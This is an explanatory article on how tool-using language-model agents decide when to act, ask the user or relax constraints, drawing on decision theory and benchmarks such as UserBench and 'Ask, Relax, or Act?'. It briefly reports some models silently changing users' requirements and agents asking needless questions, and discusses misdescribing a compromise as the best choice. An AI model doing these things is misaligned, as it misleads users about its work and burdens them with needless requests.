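# How language-model agents decide with tools when they know only part of what the user wants

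## What does an agent have to decide when the user has said only part of what they want?

A language-model agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal, calling outside software and exchanging messages with a user. People who ask agents to book travel, buy goods or draw up schedules rarely say everything that matters to them. Someone who types "find me a hotel near the station for Thursday" probably has unstated views about price, noise and breakfast. A preference is any feature of the outcome that the user cares about, and a request is underspecified when it leaves out preferences that the right choice depends on.

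Preferences can be missing from a request for different reasons. *ACCORD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel agents, opens with a user who wants a flight to New York but forgot to give dates. They would accept a layover but not a higher price, and every flight on offer is over their budget. They will not realise they need checked luggage until they see a fare that includes it. Avoiding layovers is a soft preference, which the user would partly give up for something else. The price limit is closer to a hard constraint, a preference that nothing else can make up for, although the user may have to relax even a hard constraint if no flight meets it.

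### The three moves

A language model on its own only produces text. To look things up or take actions, it makes tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software such as a flight search or a booking system. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which a developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, the model emits a request in that form, and other software runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. In the weather example in OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the model writes its reply only after the application sends it the temperature in Paris along with the original prompt. An agent that has not called the hotel search therefore has no information about Thursday's rooms, even if it can describe them fluently.

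At each step the agent can call a tool to get information, speak to the user, or commit to a choice. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a travel-planning environment, the agent can search a database, message the traveller, or submit the option it recommends. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents similar options through web search, a Python executor, a tool for asking the user and a tool for finalizing the answer.

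Committing is often a tool call too, since a booking is sent as a structured request just as a search is. But the agent can repeat a search without changing anything, while a booking spends the user's money and may be impossible to undo.

Sensible agents can choose different next steps. Song and colleagues report that when a parent asks how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asks which device it is, while GPT gives instructions for several devices without asking. Either response may suit the parent. But GPT's approach depends on the task being to give information, because one answer can then cover several cases. It would not work for booking a hotel, since a traveller who needs one room for one night cannot use three bookings.

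### What the agent may be missing

An agent that is not ready to commit may lack facts about the world, knowledge of the user's preferences, or any option that satisfies the request. It can look up facts in databases and web pages with a tool call, but to learn the user's preferences it has to talk to the user. Incomplete knowledge of what the user wants is called preference uncertainty, and getting the user to reveal a preference, through a question, an example or an explanation, is called elicitation.

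Agents sometimes ask the user for facts they could look up, and sometimes fail to ask about preferences that only the user knows. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both mistakes with an airline customer who wants to move to a later flight. In one run, the agent finds out what the customer prefers but then asks for a ticket number it could have looked up with its tools, and the task stalls. In another, it retrieves the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and it books the wrong flight. In the successful run, the agent asks about the preference and looks up the rest.

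Their method compares several plausible readings of the user's goal to determine whether the missing information must come from the user or the environment. If the readings lead to different next actions, the agent needs information from the user. If the next action is unclear even within a single reading, the agent needs information from the environment.

Missing facts are far more common, at least in customer service. Li and colleagues collected 19,022 steps from recorded retail and airline conversations in which the agent faced some uncertainty, and traced 89.1% of them to the world and 10.9% to the user. GPT-5.5 labelled the steps, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. The ratio depends a good deal on the setting. The largest single group, 6,438 steps, involves tasks such as finding the customer's user ID or reservation ID, which rarely come up when someone is choosing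 a hotel. Counting steps also doesn't show how serious each mistake is. A wrong reservation number will often produce an error message, but a misread preference can produce a valid booking that the user doesn't want.

A single confidence score combines uncertainty about the action with uncertainty about the request. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) gives the example of an agent shopping for a shirt. Its confidence may be low because the shop has many similar shirts, in which case it should proceed with care, or because the user said "find me a shirt" without giving a size or colour, in which case it should ask. Matsnev therefore has the agent separately report its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request at each step, and ask the user a question when that uncertainty is high.

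Sometimes no available option meets all of the user's requirements. The agent may know both the world and the user perfectly well and still have nothing to book. It has to search to find this out, and then talk with the user about which part of the request to change. A change to a constraint that makes an impossible request possible is called a relaxation.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) defines a conflict as a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although any smaller selection from the set is achievable. For example, a traveller might be able to get a room that is any two of cheap, quiet and central, but not all three. The language model in that system has to explain the conflict and the ways to resolve it, but it is instructed that it does not know how much each goal matters, so weighing them is left to the user. In *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework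 for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026), the model goes a little further and proposes at least one relaxation for each conflict. It favours the smallest change that makes the request satisfiable, and the user chooses.

Which change is smallest depends on the traveller's preferences, though, since some would rather pay ten euros more than stay a kilometre further out. The agent can work out which relaxations would succeed, but it cannot tell from the search results which one the user would mind least.

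When a user's requirements conflict, many agents don't discuss the problem with the user. Song and colleagues found that GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller variants, generally explain the conflict and offer a feasible alternative. Qwen models, and especially Google's, more often break or change a requirement without making that clear.

### How people state their requests

Qian and colleagues name three traits of real requests. People start asking before they have fully formulated what they want (underspecification), reveal their intent over the course of the exchange (incrementality), and often hint at it instead of stating it, for social or strategic reasons (indirectness). In the paper's example of a hint, a traveller who wants direct flights never mentions them, but tells the agent, "I always keep my schedule packed tight", and says they like routes with little transit time.

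When a user expresses a preference indirectly, the agent still has to infer it. A human travel agent would probably understand that a user who mentions a packed schedule would rather not change planes. The researchers checked that each of their hints clearly implies the preference behind it, but nobody does that checking outside a test, and a user with a packed schedule might happily change planes if the connection left at a better hour.

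To study these exchanges in bulk, researchers mostly use simulated users. A simulated user is a program, usually a language model with hidden preferences, that plays the user in a test. In *UserBench*, the language model GPT-4o plays a traveller. It opens with the bare facts of the trip and hints at a preference when the agent asks about it specifically. If the agent asks something as vague as "Do you have any preferences for the car?", the traveller asks for a more concrete question. If the agent goes three turns without a good question, the traveller volunteers something. The preferences come out bit by bit, but they are all fixed from the start, so this setup doesn't cover the New York passenger, who has not yet thought about luggage and has no preference to reveal.

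Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, separate what a user wants from how the user talks. Their simulated users are parents, principals and officials who want to settle start times for ten San Francisco schools, with 59,049 possible schedules. Each has a utility function, a rule that assigns every schedule a number for how good it is for that person. The researchers instruct the simulated users to talk like people and not reveal the numbers. A parent might say, "Drop-off before 8 is tough for our family." The agent has to turn such remarks into a schedule, and decide when to ask another question and when to propose a schedule. Because the researchers know the utility function, they can measure exactly how good the final schedule is for that parent, which they could not do with a real parent.

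### The formal picture

The standard mathematical model of this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts repeatedly, its actions change the state, and it never sees that state in full. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The idea came into dialogue research through telephone systems. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews systems built when speech recognizers got 15% to 30% of words wrong in many real settings. Older systems followed a flow chart and tended to break when the recognizer made errors. A POMDP system treats the recognized words as noisy evidence about a hidden state made up of the user's goal, what the user actually said last, and the history of the dialogue. It assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and updates these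 probabilities, called the belief state, after every utterance. An agent that reads typed messages mostly avoids recognition errors, but the user's goal is still hidden because the user has not spelled it out.

*ACCORD* gives a version for agents with tools. The user has a goal $g$, such as buying running shoes, and a set of preferences $\mathcal{P} = \{p_1, \dots, p_n\}$, such as a price under $80 and the colour white. At step $t$ the state is $s_t = (s_t^{\varepsilon}, c_t)$, where $s_t^{\varepsilon}$ is the state of the environment (the shop and its stock) and $c_t$ is the conversation so far. If the agent takes an action $a_t$ in the environment, the environment changes and returns an observation $o_{t+1}$:

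$$s_{t+1}^{\varepsilon},\, o_{t+1} \sim \varepsilon(\cdot \mid s_t^{\varepsilon}, a_t)$$

If the agent instead sends the user a message $m$, the observation is the user's reply:

$$o_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{U}(\cdot \mid g, \mathcal{P}, c_t, m)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", and the draw depends on whatever is to the right of the bar. The preferences $\mathcal{P}$ appear in the rule for replies but not in the rule for tool results. The chance that a search of the shop returns a given list of shoes doesn't depend on what the user likes, so searching alone cannot tell the agent the user's preferences. This is why the airline agent could look up every flight and still not know what "later" meant.

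*ACCORD* treats $g$ and $\mathcal{P}$ as fixed properties of the user and leaves them out of the state. Since the agent cannot see them, and since they shape both the replies and the final score, one can just as well count them as part of the hidden state, as Young and colleagues do with the user's goal. The agent's belief about the preferences then follows Bayes' rule. After a reply $o$ to the message $m$,

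$$b_{\text{new}}(\mathcal{P}) \propto \mathcal{U}(o \mid g, \mathcal{P}, c_t, m)\; b_{\text{old}}(\mathcal{P})$$

The agent raises or lowers the probability of each candidate set of preferences according to how likely a user with those preferences would have been to give that reply.

Language-model agents normally produce the next action from the history of messages and tool results, without carrying out this calculation. The full problem is also too large to solve exactly. Young and colleagues noted that even a moderately sized dialogue system can have more than $10^{10}$ states, and as many actions and observations. The POMDP is useful mainly as a standard for judging decisions, because it defines what a good decision would be given what the agent could have known.

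### Three hotels

For example, a user asks an agent for a hotel room for one night and mentions that they are paying for the trip themselves. A search returns hotels A, B and C, all with rooms available. The agent considers two possibilities, that the user cares most about price or that the user cares most about quiet. Each hotel's utility, on a scale from 0 to 100, depends on which is true.

| | Hotel A | Hotel B | Hotel C | Agent's probability |
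|---|---|---|---|---|
| User cares most about price | 90 | 40 | 70 | 0.6 |
| User cares most about quiet | 30 | 90 | 70 | 0.4 |

The 0.6 could come from Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent starts with even odds, and that 60% of price-minded travellers and 40% of those who mainly want quiet would mention paying for the trip themselves. After the remark, the probability of the price type is $0.5 \times 0.6 / (0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4) = 0.6$. Weighing one type against the other also assumes that their utilities share one scale, so that a 90 for a price-minded user is as good as a 90 for a quiet-minded one.

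Here the agent has options and knows everything it needs except the user's preference. Hotel A is best for one type of user, B is best for the other, and C is second best for both. The agent can book one of the three, ask the user what matters more to them, or keep searching in the hope of finding a fourth.

### What "grounded" requires

*UserBench* calls for "grounded decisions with tools". A decision is grounded when it is based on both actual tool results and preferences that the user has stated or clearly shown. To book hotel B because it is quiet, the agent needs a search result showing that B is quiet and evidence from the user's words or conduct that quiet matters to them. It would be enough evidence of that preference if the user had turned down two cheap hotels on noisy streets.

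An agent can have accurate data but no basis for its guess about what the user wants, or it can know what the user wants and get the facts wrong. The airline agent that misread "later" had accurate flight data, but nothing the customer said supported its choice. Elsewhere in the same set of conversations, Li and colleagues found an agent that computed a sum of $255 when the tool evidence gave $305. Knowing more about the customer would not have fixed that error. Song and colleagues describe how unstated assumptions can cause problems later, such as when a user who relies on public transport books accommodation around a travel plan and only then discovers that the plan assumes a car.

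An agent can also make the right choice without enough evidence for it. If it books B on a hunch and the user turns out to love quiet, it delivers a utility of 90 by luck. The main *UserBench* score would not detect this because it depends only on which option the agent picks. Qian and colleagues suggest that training should penalize correct answers reached with too little interaction. In the hotel example, the user's remark about paying for the trip is weak evidence about price, enough to move the agent from even odds to a probability of 0.6. If the agent booked A and told the user "you wanted the cheapest", it would be reporting a wish that the user never expressed.

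## When is a choice justified although some preferences are unknown?

An agent booking a hotel can't learn all of the user's preferences before it chooses, so it needs a standard for deciding when the ones it knows are enough to justify a choice. Decision theory offers several standards, and they can lead to different choices even with only three hotels and two kinds of traveller.

### Three standards

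To maximize expected utility, the agent multiplies each hotel's utility for each type of user by the probability of that type and adds up the results. Hotel A comes to $0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 30 = 66$, hotel B to 60 and hotel C to 70, so the agent books C. The classical argument for this procedure comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. According to the summary in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a person whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing such a sum, for some probabilities and some utilities. In Savage's theory, the probabilities and utilities belong to the same person. A booking agent combines its own probabilities with its guesses about someone else's utilities, so the theorem doesn't show that the probability of 0.6 or the utility of 90 is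 right.

Minimax regret does without probabilities. Regret is the gap between the outcome chosen and the best one available, given what the user really wants. If $U$ is the set of utility functions the user might have, the largest regret of a hotel $x$ is

$$MR(x, U) = \max_{u \in U} \, \max_{x'} \, [u(x') - u(x)]$$

and the agent books the hotel for which this number is smallest. That is again C.

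| | Expected utility | Regret if price matters most | Regret if quiet matters most | Largest regret | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 66 | 0 | 60 | 60 | price type |
| Hotel B | 60 | 50 | 0 | 50 | quiet type |
| Hotel C | 70 | 20 | 20 | 20 | neither |

Under the shared-action standard, the agent acts only if one option is best under all admissible preferences, which are the complete sets of preferences consistent with what the user has said so far. If option A is best under one of these sets and option B is best under another, the agent must ask.

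Expected utility and minimax regret both select C here, but their agreement depends partly on the numbers in the example. Suppose the user drops a second hint about money, independent of the first and equally strong. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the price type rises to about 0.69, which raises A's expected utility to 71.5, just above C's 70. An agent that maximizes expected utility then books A. An agent that minimizes its largest regret still books C, and would do so even if the probability were 0.99. An agent that requires a shared action still asks, because the user might still care most about quiet.

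The standards also require different information about utilities. Halving every utility for the quiet-minded user doesn't change that user's ranking of the hotels, but it puts A ahead of C in expected utility, 60 to 56. Dividing the original utilities by four instead also gives A the smallest maximum regret, 15 against C's 20. Both calculations therefore depend on the assumed common scale. The shared-action standard depends only on which hotel each type of user ranks first, so such rescaling doesn't affect it.

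But an agent that considers only which option ranks first under each preference cannot distinguish small losses from large ones. If hotel C were worth 89 to both types, the shared-action standard would still require a question, although the answer could gain the user only one point. An option's largest regret is zero exactly when it is best under every admissible preference, so the shared-action standard amounts to minimax regret with no tolerance for loss.

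Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, notes that almost everyone accepts the principle of avoiding dominated options. An option is dominated if some other option is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. Manski sees no clearly best way to choose among the options that remain. None of the three hotels is dominated, so the principle doesn't rule any of them out.

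### Where the standards come from

The regret standard is usually traced to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), an article about Abraham Wald's book on statistical decisions. The article dealt with uncertainty about the state of the world. Savage later lost faith in minimax rules and came to regard personal probabilities as central.

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, used regret to handle a system's uncertainty about its user's utilities. They had in mind software that configures products for many different customers. They argue that it is hard to assign sensible probabilities to everything such customers might want, and much easier to set upper and lower bounds on how much a feature is worth. They also report that some procurement clients disliked assurances based on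 probabilities and wanted a guaranteed limit on how much money they might be forgoing.

They acknowledge the usual complaints about minimax regret, including that it is too cautious and that an option the agent doesn't choose can change which of the others it chooses. Suppose hotel C is full and hotel A is slightly quieter than before, worth 35 to the quiet type. The largest regrets are 55 for A and 50 for B, so the agent books B. Then a very cheap, very noisy hotel D appears, worth 100 to the price type and 0 to the quiet type. B's largest regret rises to 60, A's stays at 55, and D's is 90. The agent switches from B to A because of a hotel it doesn't book. Maximizing expected utility never produces this kind of reversal.

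Boutilier and colleagues respond to the criticism of excessive caution by using regret to guide questions to the user. If the largest regret is too high, the system asks a question that will reduce it, then recalculates. In their experiments, a fairly small number of questions reduced the largest regret to very low levels, often to zero.

The shared-action standard has a precursor in voting theory. *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) considers elections in which some voters have ranked only some of the candidates. A possible winner is a candidate who wins under at least one way of completing the rankings, and a necessary winner wins under all of them. Suppose the candidate with the most first places wins, 60 of 100 voters put Smith first, and the other 40 have not yet ranked a late entrant. Smith is a necessary winner, so there is no need to ask the 40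 for their complete rankings.

Konczak and Lang regard the questioning as finished only when the possible and necessary winners are the same. Under the shared-action standard, an agent can stop sooner. If the vote were split 50–50, Smith could at worst tie for first and would still be a necessary winner, although the late entrant might also tie. An agent that needs only one acceptable outcome could pick Smith without learning more. In the hotel example, A and B are possible winners, C is not, and there is no necessary winner.

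### A test of acting, asking and relaxing

In October 2026, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turned the shared-action standard into a test for language models. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied the airline conversations.) Let $P$ be the known preferences, $\mathrm{Comp}(P)$ the complete rankings consistent with them, and $C$ the hard constraints. For a complete ranking $p$, the set $\Gamma(p, C)$ contains the acceptable actions, which usually means all those tied for best. The shared actions are

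$$\mathcal{R} = \bigcap_{p \in \mathrm{Comp}(P)} \Gamma(p, C)$$

If $\mathcal{R}$ is not empty, the model should choose any member and act. If $\mathcal{R}$ is empty but every possible ranking has some acceptable action, it should ask about the preference that determines which action is acceptable. If the preferences are complete and $\Gamma$ is still empty, no option meets the constraints, so asking about preferences cannot help. The model should then propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints and an action that is valid after the change.

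The same test applies when a group hasn't decided how to combine its members' rankings. If an action is acceptable by every rule under consideration, the model should take it. Otherwise, it should ask which rule to use.

The tasks come in matched pairs. Both members of a pair have the same kind of gap or constraint, but only one of them calls for a question or a relaxation. In one group of six tasks, four residents are choosing among four apartments:

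| What varies | Task | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Resident 1 hasn't ranked apartment 1 against 3 | Act: apartment 1 |
| Preferences | Resident 1 hasn't ranked apartment 1 against 2 | Ask resident 1 to compare them |
| Rule for combining rankings | Lowest total of ranks, or most first places | Act: apartment 4 |
| Rule for combining rankings | The best worst rank is a third possible rule | Ask which rule applies |
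| Constraints | Rent up to 10,000, commute up to 18 minutes | Act: apartment 3 |
| Constraints | Rent up to 7,000, commute up to 18 minutes | Relax one of the limits |

In the first pair, the household wants the apartment whose lowest position on any resident's list is as high as possible. Resident 1 hasn't ranked apartment 1 against apartment 3, but this makes no difference to the choice. Two other residents rank apartment 1 third, and it can't be last on anyone's list whichever way resident 1 ranks the two, while apartment 3 is already last on two lists. If resident 1 instead hasn't ranked apartment 1 against apartment 2, the choice depends on the missing comparison, because one of them will be last on that resident's list and the other will win.

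In the last task, the model can raise the rent limit to 10,000 and choose apartment 3, or raise the commute limit to 52 minutes and choose apartment 4. Both changes count as minimal because each affects only one limit, and the test doesn't weigh rent against commute time.

The four types of task are apartment choice, meeting scheduling, allocating objects to people, and stable matching, which means pairing two groups so that no two people would both rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. Each type has three problem sizes and three random seeds, which gives 36 combinations. Each combination has 20 groups of six tasks, for a total of 4,320 tasks. Exact solvers computed the correct labels and fixed programs checked the answers, so no language model acted as judge.

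The main tasks take a single turn and use no tools. The prompt contains every option and every known ranking, states that a comparison is missing, and lists acting, asking and relaxing as the possible responses. An agent booking a hotel has to search for the options and notice for itself that it doesn't know whether the user minds noise. The rule also covers only one gap at a time. The traveller who gave no dates for New York also couldn't afford any of the flights, and the rule doesn't specify which problem to deal with first.

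### Asking when it could have acted

GPT-6 Astra chose the right next step in 92.57% of the tasks. It got both tasks right in 85.56% of the pairs and all six right in 65.00% of the groups. If its errors on the two tasks in a pair were unrelated, its expected pair score would be 85.28%, close to the observed score, so the lower score on pairs isn't evidence of a separate weakness. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 87.25% on single tasks and 76.39% on pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.50% and 83.01%.

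Of Astra's 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. It was right on 99.2% of the tasks where the correct response was a question or a relaxation, and on 86.0% of those where it was an action. Most of Claude's errors, 468 of 551, were also on tasks where acting was correct.

Difficulty with the calculation may explain part of this. Astra was right on 97.8% of the apartment tasks, which most resemble booking a hotel, but on only 81.4% of the allocation tasks. Eight people can receive eight objects in 40,320 ways, and the model has to find an allocation that is best under both possible rankings before it can justifiably act. If it fails to find one, it may wrongly conclude that it needs to ask.

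Calculation cannot be the whole explanation, though. In a separate test of 480 tasks, the researchers listed the acceptable actions for every possible case, so Claude only had to check whether the lists had an action in common. It answered all 240 tasks correctly when the lists shared no action, and 211 of 240 when they shared at least one. All 29 errors came from one type of task, in which the lists shared several actions. Claude could have taken any of the shared actions, but it asked for a preference instead. Perhaps it treated the choice among several acceptable actions as one that only the user could make.

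### How much depended on the prompt

A model can choose the correct label and still give an unusable answer. A model that decides to ask must also ask about the right comparison, and a model that decides to relax must supply a permitted change and an action that works after it. Only 50.79% of Astra's responses passed these further checks. The gap between choosing the right label and passing the checks was widest for relaxation, where Astra chose the right label in all 720 tasks but none of its responses passed.

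The cause was mostly the wording of the prompt. All 720 of those responses lacked an action in the field that the checking program read. Some gave the action in a different field, and the original prompt had not consistently explained where it belonged. The researchers then gave the models 2,160 of the same tasks with the required fields spelled out. Astra now chose the right label in 94.58% of the tasks and gave a fully usable answer in 94.40%, a difference of four responses.

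Some of Claude's failures were more substantial. In one allocation task, two people were both required to receive the same object. Claude correctly proposed dropping one of the requirements, but then gave that object to two people anyway.

Spelling out the required answer also changed the decisions. In another 540 pairs, the two members share certain surface features, such as the number of acceptable actions in each possible case, so that a model can't use those features as a shortcut. Astra got both members right in 76.67% of these pairs with the original wording and in 98.33% with the required answer spelled out. When the missing information was a preference, its score rose from 43.89% to 97.78%. Claude and Gemini also improved, but by less.

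The effect was smaller on the main tasks. Astra's pair score rose from 85.74% to 89.17% when the prompt spelled out the fields, and to 95.19% when it also requested evidence, such as the best action under each possible ranking. Writing down those actions already completes most of the steps in applying the rule. A general reminder that Astra could ask or relax when necessary made little difference, and its unnecessary interventions fell only from 52 to 48 in 540 tasks.

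The original scores therefore reflect the prompts as well as the models' judgement. For an agent with tools, the more explicit prompts are probably the better comparison, since a developer normally defines the fields of each tool call in advance. Formatting can still obscure a model's ability. In a two-step version, where the model received an answer to its question and then had to act, Astra completed 535 of 540 tasks and Gemini completed six. The checking program had rejected 501 of Gemini's first responses because they were wrapped in code-block markers.

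### Who decides which preferences are admissible?

In the test, each preference task hides one comparison, which leaves exactly two admissible rankings. A real traveller might also care about breakfast, a lift or a late check-in, and someone has to decide which of these possibilities count. Manski treats the list of possible states as subjective because it consists of whatever the decision maker believes could occur.

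The strictness of the shared-action standard depends on which preferences are on this list. An agent that doesn't consider noise will find hotel A best under every preference it does consider, and will book A without asking. If it instead includes every conceivable preference, it will almost never find a shared action and will keep asking.

Unlikely preferences affect the other standards very differently. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.01 to a third type of user, who needs step-free access. Only hotel A has it, so A is worth 90 to this user and the other hotels are worth 0. C's expected utility falls from 70 to 69.3 and is still the highest. But C's largest regret rises from 20 to 90, so an agent that minimizes its largest regret books A. Both choices seem reasonable, because the need is improbable but a user who can't get into the hotel would lose the whole night's stay.

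Boutilier and colleagues start with wide bounds on the user's preferences and use the user's answers to narrow them. This is safer than starting with a short list of possible preferences. As the agent learns more, possible winners can drop out but never return, and new necessary winners can appear but never drop out. The user has to answer some extra questions if the list starts too long, but if it omits the user's actual preferences, the agent may book the wrong hotel with no sign of a mistake.

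An agent that has probabilities for the user's possible preferences can also check how much the best choice depends on those preferences. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) do this for ground vehicle design in *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty*. They draw many possible sets of preferences at random, find the best design for each, and look at how much these designs vary. Wide variation suggests that the designer may need to learn more about the preferences. In the hotel example, A would be best in 60% of the draws, B in 40% and C in none. This correctly shows that the preference matters, but not how much the user would lose with C.

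### Options the user cannot compare

So far the missing preference has been something that the user could reveal. Konczak and Lang also mention voters who refuse to compare two candidates, and Xia and Conitzer (2011), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, note that comparing two alternatives isn't always possible. A traveller who has to choose between a cheap, noisy room and an expensive, quiet one may be unable to say which is better. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent traveller would choose whichever room became one euro cheaper, while someone who can't compare the rooms may still be unable to choose after the discount.

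The shared-action standard does not work here. The agent treats the missing comparison as two possible rankings, finds that no hotel is best under both, and asks the user. If the user replies "I can't say", both rankings remain possible and the agent has to ask again. Konczak and Lang think their approach is better suited to preferences that exist but are unknown, and *Ask, Relax, or Act?* assumes throughout that a complete ranking exists.

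Pressing users for an answer can make them look irrational to an AI assistant. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this happens when people have to choose between options they cannot compare, since they may pick A one day and B the next. In the models they build on, an assistant has less reason to defer to the user's decisions if it is very sure what the user wants and regards the user as irrational. They conclude that an assistant should be able to represent incomplete preferences.

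For a booking agent, this means accepting "I can't say" as an answer. It can remove any hotel that is worse than another by the user's own account, show the user the rest, and let them pick. It can also offer to pick for them. If the user says "just book one of them", the agent has permission to choose, even though the user has not ranked the remaining hotels.

### Compromise or evasion?

Hotel C raises a different worry, because the agent can tell in advance that it would book another hotel if it knew the user's type. A user of either type loses 20 points with C, whereas A has a 0.6 probability of being exactly right.

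C has the advantage that the loss cannot be larger than that. Boutilier and colleagues remark that a good expected result does little to console a user whose actual result is very bad, and a user who values quiet would lose 60 points in hotel A. Here C also has the highest expected utility, so even an agent that doesn't mind risk has a reason to book it.

The case for compromise is weaker when the middle option is poor. Let $c$ be hotel C's utility to both types. An agent that maximizes expected utility books C only if $c$ is above 66, hotel A's expected utility. An agent that minimizes its largest regret books C whenever $c$ is above 40, because C's largest regret, $90 - c$, is then smaller than B's 50. With $c = 45$, this second agent would pass up hotel A for a hotel that neither type likes much, and its largest possible regret would be only five points lower than with B.

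The agent also learns nothing about the user by compromising. If the same user needs a room in another city next month, the agent will be just as unsure of their preferences on price and quiet as before. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* makes the related point that a limit on regret for one set of options does not generally carry over to another.

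Whether C is a good decision therefore depends largely on whether the agent could have asked. If the user is on a plane and the last rooms are being booked, C is a sensible choice. But when the user is available to answer, one truthful answer would let the agent book a hotel worth 90, so booking C without asking is an evasion unless the question would burden the user more than the answer would help. In either case, the agent should describe the choice accurately. It can say that it didn't know whether price or quiet mattered more and picked a hotel that does fairly well on both, but it shouldn't call C the best hotel for the user, because that would be false for both types of user.

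## How can an agent tell whether a question is worth asking?

A question is worth asking if the answer should improve the choice enough to outweigh the burden on the user. In the hotel example, a truthful answer about price and quiet lets the agent book a hotel worth 90. Without asking, its best choice is hotel C, worth 70, so the answer improves the expected outcome by 20 points.

Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal an unknown quantity, and worked out what a decision maker should pay to learn it. In the UBC Wiki's example of a sports bet, the value of knowing the result in advance is the most the bettor would pay a fortune teller for it. Likewise, the question to the hotel user is worth asking only if the user's loss of time and patience amounts to no more than 20 points.

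In general, let $b(\theta)$ be the agent's probability that the user is of type $\theta$, and $U(\theta, a)$ the utility of action $a$ to that type. The value of acting now is

$$V(b) = \max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

and the value of a question $q$ is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where $y$ runs over the possible answers and $b_y$ is the agent's belief after hearing $y$. For the hotels, $V(b)$ is 70 and $V(b_y)$ is 90 after either answer.

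All of the gain comes from booking a different hotel. If the agent were going to book C whatever the user said, the answer would be worth nothing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general. It also proves that an answer never has negative value to an agent that adapts to it, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that asking leaves the options unchanged. If the last rooms in A and C sell out while the agent waits for a reply, asking may leave the user worse off.

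### Unreliable answers

People misread questions, answer in a hurry, or say whatever sounds reasonable. Suppose users of either type answer correctly 80% of the time. If the user says "price", Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.86 that price matters most to them, and hotel A has an expected utility of 81.4. If they say "quiet", the probability that they mainly want quiet is 0.73, and hotel B has an expected utility of 76.4. The agent will hear "price" 56% of the time, so its expected utility after asking is 79.2, and the question is worth 9.2 points.

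| Chance that the answer is correct | Booking after "price" | Booking after "quiet" | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A | B | 20 |
| 90% | A | B | 14.6 |
| 80% | A | B | 9.2 |
| 70% | A | B | 3.8 |
| 60% | A | C | 0.8 |
| 55% | C | C | 0 |

If the answer is wrong 20% of the time, the question loses more than half its value. Once the chance of a correct answer falls below about 57%, the agent should book C whichever answer it gets, so it has no reason to ask.

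### What a question costs

The agent has to compare the value of a question with its burden on the user on the same scale, and nobody has a good measure of how many points to deduct for making a traveller read and answer a question. Researchers mostly assume a figure. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) assigns a utility of $n - k - B$ to a user who has $n$ preferences, answers $k$ questions and then gets an output with $B$ wrong guesses. Each question therefore lowers utility by as much as one more correct preference raises it, though the paper also tries other ratios. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead let users say how many words they are willing to read and write per message. A message within that limit carries no penalty, and one twice as long as the limit carries a penalty equal to the value of a perfect result.

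The agent also has to compare asking first with proposing an option and letting the user correct it. Suppose the agent can show the user a proposed booking before paying for it, and that any reply longer than "yes" takes five points off the result for the user's effort. If the agent asks first, the expected result is $90 - 5 = 85$. If it proposes hotel A, 60% of users accept, and the other 40% object to the noise and get hotel B, so the expected result is $90 - 0.4 \times 5 = 88$. Proposing is better here because most users don't need to explain anything, but it only works while the choice can still be changed.

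Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an agent, REVOIR, that makes this comparison. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, using a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. When the agent's answer ended the conversation, REVOIR asked an average of 1.9 to 5.6 questions with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the word budget. When the user could correct the answer, it needed two to four questions and corrections combined, and its answers were about as good. Every other method tested asked more questions when corrections were possible, even though questions were less necessary.

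### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the formula into a procedure that a language model can follow without further training. Before each turn, the agent goes through these steps:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It writes a few candidate questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes and no.
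3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each possible want would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each answer.
4. It adds each possible answer to the conversation as if the user had given it, and estimates the probabilities again. The agent then computes the expected utility of the best action under the new probabilities.
5. The agent averages these utilities over the possible answers and subtracts the utility of acting now and the cost $c$ of a question. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it and returns to step 1. Otherwise it acts.

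If asking a question subtracts five points, the hotel agent's question is worth $90 - 70 - 5 = 15$ points, so the agent would ask it. After a reliable answer, learning more about price and quiet would not change the booking, so the agent would stop asking.

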